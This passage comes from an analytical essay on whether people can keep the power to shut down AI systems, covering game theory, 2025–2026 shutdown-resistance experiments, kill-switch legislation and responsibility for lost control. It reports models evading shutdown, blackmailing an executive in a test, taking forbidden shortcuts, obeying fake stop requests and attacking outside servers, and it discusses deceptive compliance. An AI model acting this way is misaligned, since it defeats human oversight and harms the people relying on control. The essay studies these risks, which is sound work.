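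The result is much the same as under ordinary negligence law, which Hilbert wants to organise rather than replace. His more original argument is that this law may fail in practice because several companies' contributions are hard to separate, outsiders can't examine the systems that contain the evidence, those systems change after release, and lawsuits take years. For the first problem, he points to US toxic waste law, which can make one polluter pay for a whole clean-up if nobody can divide the damage.

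For the second, he suggests that when foreseeable harm occurs, the company should have to prove it took adequate care. This could matter more to the hinge supplier than any theory about intent, because the supplier doesn't know the developer's tests exist. At present, the supplier's lawyers would have to ask for the right documents and fight over access to them. Under Hilbert's presumption, the developer would have to produce evidence of its own care, and its tests would show it knew about the problem before selling the agent.

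## Shutdown tests: whether people could lose the power to intervene

A court can divide the hinge supplier's loss because the break-in is over and the furniture maker can still switch its agent off. Some people expect that a more advanced AI system will one day be immune to human intervention. They could mean any of four things:

- The system resists, for example by disabling its off switch or misleading the person who might use it.
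- It runs where nobody can reach it.
- It does its damage before anyone can respond.
- People could stop it but won't, because they depend on it.

Only resistance requires a system that works against people. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $440 million in about 45 minutes, though the software did nothing to protect itself. Dependence doesn't even require a fault. A dental practice whose agent has run the appointment book for three years can switch it off in a second, but then nobody will know which patients are coming on Monday. Researchers have mostly tested for resistance, so there is much less evidence about the other three.

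### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid shutdown

A machine could resist being switched off even if it doesn't fear death. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It can't fetch coffee once it's switched off, so disabling the switch helps it do its job. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because almost any goal, however different from the others, makes it useful to keep running.

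The philosopher Elliott Thornley made the argument more exact in *The Shutdown Problem*. He proved three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some seemingly innocent conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when that means giving up something else they value. Roughly, an agent that cares only about outcomes will prefer either what it expects to happen if it keeps running or what it expects if it stops, and either preference gives it a reason to interfere with the button.

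In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that these arguments need more assumptions than their supporters admit. An agent can have several goals, and one of them might be to respect people's wishes. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds in the street, but drops it when asked. An agent might similarly prefer to keep working unless somebody tells it to stop. This doesn't fully answer Thornley, since such an agent might still try to avoid being told to stop, just as a dog that wants to eat may run off before its owner can speak.

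Thorstad also points out that resisting shutdown falls far short of causing a catastrophe. Most goals would be much harder to achieve after a catastrophe, so supporters of the instrumental convergence argument have to explain why an agent would risk one. He is right that instrumental convergence alone doesn't show how likely resistance is, because that depends on what a system has learned to pursue and how it weighs its goals.

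### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose a household robot is clearing out a garage and finds a box of papers. Its designers built it to do what is best for its owner, but it has incomplete information about what that is. It estimates an 80% chance that the papers are rubbish, which would make throwing them away worth +10 to her, and a 20% chance that they are letters she treasures, which would make it worth −20.

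The robot can throw the papers away without asking, switch itself off, or tell the owner its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off. If she always judges correctly, she will let it throw away rubbish and stop it from throwing away letters.

| The robot's choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | Nothing happens | 0 |
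| Let the owner decide | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 | 8 |

The robot's best choice is to leave the switch alone, because its owner presses it only when doing so helps her. The robot therefore needs no separate rule about obeying her.

Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whatever is in the box. Letting her decide is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e*, which comes to 8 − 12*e*. If she is wrong a tenth of the time, that is 6.8, still well above 4. But if she is wrong more than a third of the time, the robot does better for her by ignoring the switch. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, which should not offer the child an off switch.

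A robot that is certain the papers are rubbish gains nothing by letting the owner decide. Acting is worth 10, and deferring is worth the same, or less if she might make a mistake. If the robot is certain but wrong, she loses her letters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend building machines that are unsure what people want and that treat an attempt to switch them off as evidence that they have made a mistake.

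One problem is that the robot's uncertainty may not last. If it studies its owner until it is 98% sure about the papers, acting is worth 9.4, and deferring is better only if she is wrong less than about 4% of the time. Few people are that reliable. A machine that has already learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them, which critics call the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. In their game, the machine can learn about its objective only from the human's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult those sources and decide for itself.

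The owner's error rate also depends on what she can see. If the box is closed, she may be wrong half the time, however sensible she is. People supervising a system that knows far more than they do would often be in her position. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who don't see everything.

The original paper assumed that people mostly err when little is at stake, but a tired or deceived supervisor can be wrong about something important. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions "typically not realistic" and works out what the robot would do whatever it believes and however the human errs.

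Designers could make the robot less confident than its evidence justifies, but then it would ask about every box and be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of options a machine has. A company that sells robots would be tempted to make them too confident.

The game's main limitation is that it assumes the robot aims at its owner's good, an aim nobody can simply write into existing language models. Developers train these models on text and reward them for doing well at tasks. The game therefore shows what a well-designed machine would have reason to do, but experiments are needed to find out how existing models behave.

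### Palisade's tests

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, published the best-known shutdown tests in 2025. Its researchers gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model in a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it got round the shutdown and answered more problems.

According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. With instructions to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instructions specified that this applied even if the work was unfinished. It still resisted 2% of the time when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

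Some details are more worrying than these averages. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Those are supposed to outrank anything a user types, so a developer might expect less resistance. Palisade also found more resistance when it told models they would "never run again", according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*.

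In December 2025, Palisade moved the test from a simulated computer to a robot. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that, as before, instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not end it.

Anthropic tested resistance differently in 2025, by giving models access to a fictional company's emails. The emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Perez reports that leading models from several developers blackmailed the executive in 79% to 96% of runs. The scenario left models few other options, so these figures are a poor guide to how often models would resort to blackmail in real use. But the test shows that a model can resist shutdown by putting pressure on the person who controls it, without tampering with the shutdown mechanism.

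### Were the models confused?

Soon after Palisade's first results, researchers at Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation. A person had told the models both to solve maths problems and to allow shutdown, and the models may not have known which instruction took priority. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, describes a version of the test run on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each set of instructions. This version counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even a brief look around the computer.

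| What Gemini 2.5 Pro had been told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Only to do the maths problems | 7% |
| Also to allow itself to be shut down | 84% |
| That shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting. When the order to shut down came after the work was done, all three models complied every time, even with the original instructions. None of the models resisted most when it was about to be wiped, which is when a model that valued its own survival should have. Gemini's written reasoning often described the shutdown message as possibly part of the puzzle.

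This is good evidence against a strong survival instinct, but it is less reassuring about the coffee robot. One reader objected that the models may well have recognised that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, but given more weight to a clear order. On this view, developers can suppress each bad shortcut by forbidding it, but they can't list every shortcut in advance. A member of the team replied that the models were protecting one particular task, which doesn't show a general tendency to preserve themselves.

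The two explanations are compatible, and people on both sides now agree that the models were mostly trying to complete their task, which is also why the coffee robot resists shutdown. The DeepMind tests showed that, in 2025, a carefully written instruction could overcome this resistance.

Careful instructions are a weak safeguard, though. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than DeepMind's, as DeepMind confirmed, and an employee trying to stop an agent in an emergency is unlikely to test several wordings first. DeepMind regards this as a risk of accidents rather than of AI systems with their own agenda, but an accident with a power grid can be very serious.

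### Newer models at ordinary work

Tests in 2026 have used more realistic work. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office-like tasks, such as submitting an analysis before the machine running the model was due to be taken out of service. Each task had an approved procedure and an unapproved shortcut, such as tampering with the shutdown controls or taking another team's budget.

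The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference, but blocking the approved procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. Most models that took the shortcut had tried the approved procedure first.

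OpenAI's agents were in a similar position in July 2026, when many of their tasks may have been impossible. Giving models an approved way to report that they are stuck seems promising. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, it reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4. A reminder of the rules worked equally well.

In the largest recent test, *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took records of agents doing programming work, inserted a message telling the agent to stop, and observed how it responded. In 63,000 trials with seven models, the agents could check a digital signature to confirm that their operator had sent the message. They failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of trials, depending on the type of work.

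The signature check matters because an agent shouldn't obey everyone who tells it to stop. Without one, the agents had to guess whether a stop request was genuine. The researchers also hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read while working, and the right response to these was to carry on. The table shows the results for the task on which models most often failed to comply.

| Model | Ignored or refused a request it could verify | Ignored or refused a request it could not verify | Obeyed a fake request |
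|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 seems too reluctant to stop in the middle column, but the same caution led it to refuse nearly all the fake requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped, whoever was asking, which is also a fault because a burglar could stop an agent that guards a building. In a real case that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave a stranger its administrator rights because he had changed his display name to match its owner's.

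Better authentication won't prevent every failure. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on, often because they put the task first. Kimi K3 received a message saying that its budget was nearly spent and ordering it to stop, and treated this as a reason to work faster. In the trials without signatures, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning that the agent kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. A monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed these failures.

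Overall, the 2026 results are much better than Palisade's from a year earlier, though the tests differ too much to measure progress. The tests also leave out the most important kind of resistance. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop. They also did not test models that had acquired harmful goals in training.

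An agent that always stops when asked can still do great harm before anyone asks. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the most compliant models in this test, but it ran some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Out of reach, too fast or too useful

Refusing to stop does not by itself keep a model running. Perez explains that a model only produces text, and an ordinary program turns that text into actions such as sending an email or moving money. People can stop that program by cancelling its passwords, closing its accounts or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes.

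This works only for people who control the program. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it, and the same would be true of an agent that copied itself onto strangers' computers. Stopping one part of a system may also leave the rest running. When OpenAI cleaned its server in July, the agents soon built another message board. But they were still on OpenAI's computers, so the company could end the whole test once it understood what was happening.

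The delay in July came mostly from people not knowing what was happening. The agents were inside Hugging Face's servers for about two days before it locked them out, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until several days later. A faster shutdown switch would have made little difference, but better monitoring might have prevented the attack. Some harms do happen too fast for anyone to stop, such as those caused by a bad instruction to a robot arm or a flood of automated trades, so people have to set limits beforehand. Railways limit train speeds for a similar reason, because trains need a long distance to stop.

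Perez searched a public database of harm involving AI for evidence of whether people stop these systems in practice. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could in principle have done so, they usually lacked the legal authority in cases such as deepfakes and fraud, and the technical means in cases involving physical machines and agents. The percentage is rough, because two language models sorted the incidents and the database contains only reported ones. But it suggests that resistance to being stopped is far from the only reason harmful systems keep running.

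People sometimes have an off switch and don't use it. In February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station and his shirt tightened round his throat. Passengers walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The passengers didn't depend on the escalator and had little reason to hesitate. A hospital manager deciding whether to switch off a system that schedules every operation would have much more reason to hesitate, and might wait much longer.

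Governments and companies can still switch off a leading model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and had restored them worldwide by 1 July. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Withdrawing a model after hospitals, banks and power companies had relied on it for years would be much harder, even if everyone agreed it was dangerous.

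### Normal technology or loss of control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who doubted that safety could be a property of models, also doubt that people will lose control of them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They argue that an AI system gains power only if people give it power, and that people will be reluctant to do so before it has proved reliable in less important work. They expect organisations to rely on familiar protections, such as limited permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs, and they expect many people's jobs to become supervising AI.

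Perez's distinction between a model and its program supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, as do the low rates of resistance in 2026. But the Hugging Face attack is a problem for it. They expect organisations to notice unreliable behaviour and correct it while little is at stake. OpenAI noticed such behaviour in May and June but restarted the tests in July. Its agents also did their damage before the company had deployed them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI neglected the protections they recommend, and that Hugging Face stopped the attack. Still, their prediction depends on companies using those protections even when they are in a hurry.

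Other researchers expect people to lose control. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers can't choose the goals an AI system acquires in training. A system much more capable than people would, they argue, pursue goals nobody intended, and people would not get a second attempt at training it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect weaker systems to give a reliable warning, because a capable system would have reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it.

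Good results in a shutdown test don't prove that a model is safe, because a model that complies may be waiting for a better time to resist. But this argument can make evidence seem irrelevant, since resistance confirms the danger and compliance doesn't count against it. Written reasoning and records of what agents do when they think nobody is watching can help to distinguish real compliance from a hidden plan, as long as developers preserve them. So far they mostly show agents trying to finish a task or get a better score. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. These findings are a reason to doubt that existing models are hiding a plan, though they don't settle what a much more capable system would do.

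Many of the people who work on the next AI models, and so know them best, seem worried. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have unreleased models that were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Outsiders can't check such reports without seeing the tests, and "hard to contain" could mean anything from a clever trick to a serious escape. But the published shutdown tests cover older models, so they can't show that the employees are wrong.

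Nobody has shown that an AI system can already defeat a determined effort to stop it, but people may lose the power to stop one if they don't work to keep it. The employees' fears are a reason to test shutdown regularly and to limit what agents can access. So is Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism, because their forecast assumes that people will do these things.

### Kill switches

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely. In September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked outside organisations, he asked state agencies for new recommendations, including on a kill switch, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch"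 creation* reports that his order did not itself require companies to install a kill switch.

Under the recommendations released in November, developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut a model down in an emergency, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It could also limit the use of AI to design its successors without human input, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

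To issue an emergency order, California officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect at once, but a court would review it and the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the danger had passed.

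These details matter more than the switch. Perez examined 40 laws and other rules on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when the system may run again. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but leaves open who may order its use. Such details mattered in the American order of June 2026, when the government pointed to a way round Fable's safeguards but disclosed no specific security finding, and Anthropic argued that the problem was narrow and already known. California's proposal at least specifies who decides, on what evidence and with what review.

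The proposal would help most where a company could stop its system but prefers not to, and less with the other kinds of immunity. An official can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A 48-hour reporting deadline is a great improvement, but a company can't report an attack if it doesn't know its own agents are responsible, as happened with OpenAI in July. Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, also reports that a kill switch might not be technically feasible. One is clearly feasible for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, because Anthropic used one in June. Stopping agents spread across many companies' systems might take several switches, which is why Perez wants a duty to preserve the ability to stop an agent wherever that ability exists.

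On 23 November Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation, which he wanted lawmakers to pass within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). In early December California still had no power to order such a shutdown, and the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, had not become law.

On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Almost every government could sign the principle, so its value will depend on what counts as control. People have little control over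 an AI system if they are allowed to shut it down but can't tell when they should, or if their government could not bear the consequences of shutting it down.

### Who is responsible if control is lost

Suppose a water company lets an AI system run its treatment plants. Over five years, managers remove the manual valves to save money, dismiss the operators who can run the plants without the system, and let it install its own updates. In the sixth year it puts far too much chlorine in the water. The two people on duty see the readings but have no way to stop it.

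Those two deserve no blame for failing to do what nobody could have done. The managers could not stop the system that night either, but they had earlier given up the power to do so. Like the driver with epilepsy who set out anyway, they can be to blame for a harm they could not prevent when it happened, because they could have prevented it earlier. The regulator who approved removing the valves can also be to blame, and so can the developer if it knew that the system ignored some requests to stop.

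This answer works only if giving up control was unreasonable, and sometimes it is reasonable. Some aircraft have software that can overrule the pilots, because that prevents more crashes than it causes. The water company's managers might have a similar defence if they had tested the system thoroughly and found that operators made more dangerous mistakes than it did. That would not excuse removing the valves, though, since they could have used the system and kept the valves for emergencies. The more serious and permanent the possible harm, the better the reasons have to be for giving up the ability to intervene.

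It would also be hard to find one decision that gave control away. Each manager could say, perhaps truthfully, that the plant was still safe after their own change. This is the problem of many hands, spread over several years. Someone therefore needs a duty to review the changes as a whole, for example by testing each year whether the plant can run without the system. A director who cancelled the test to save money would be an obvious person to blame, and one who never arranged it would be almost as much to blame.

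Companies will say they had no choice because their competitors were handing over control too. This is a partial excuse for a small company that would otherwise have gone bankrupt, but a poor one for a company that helped set the pace or lobbied against rules that would have bound everyone. Lawmakers can remove the excuse by imposing the same duty on all competitors. Lawmakers who understand the danger and decline to act share responsibility for what follows.

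In 2015 a manager could reasonably have said that nobody expected software to work round a shutdown. That excuse is much weaker for AI developers after Palisade's tests and the Hugging Face attack, and it will soon be weak for their customers too. People who inherit a system that nobody can stop will have a better excuse, because they never had the control that others gave up.

Blaming people afterwards would do little good if the loss of control were permanent or the harm catastrophic, so the duties have to apply earlier, while a regulator can still make the water company put the valves back. Records of who approved each change would also protect the two people on duty, whom investigators would otherwise probably question first and blame most.
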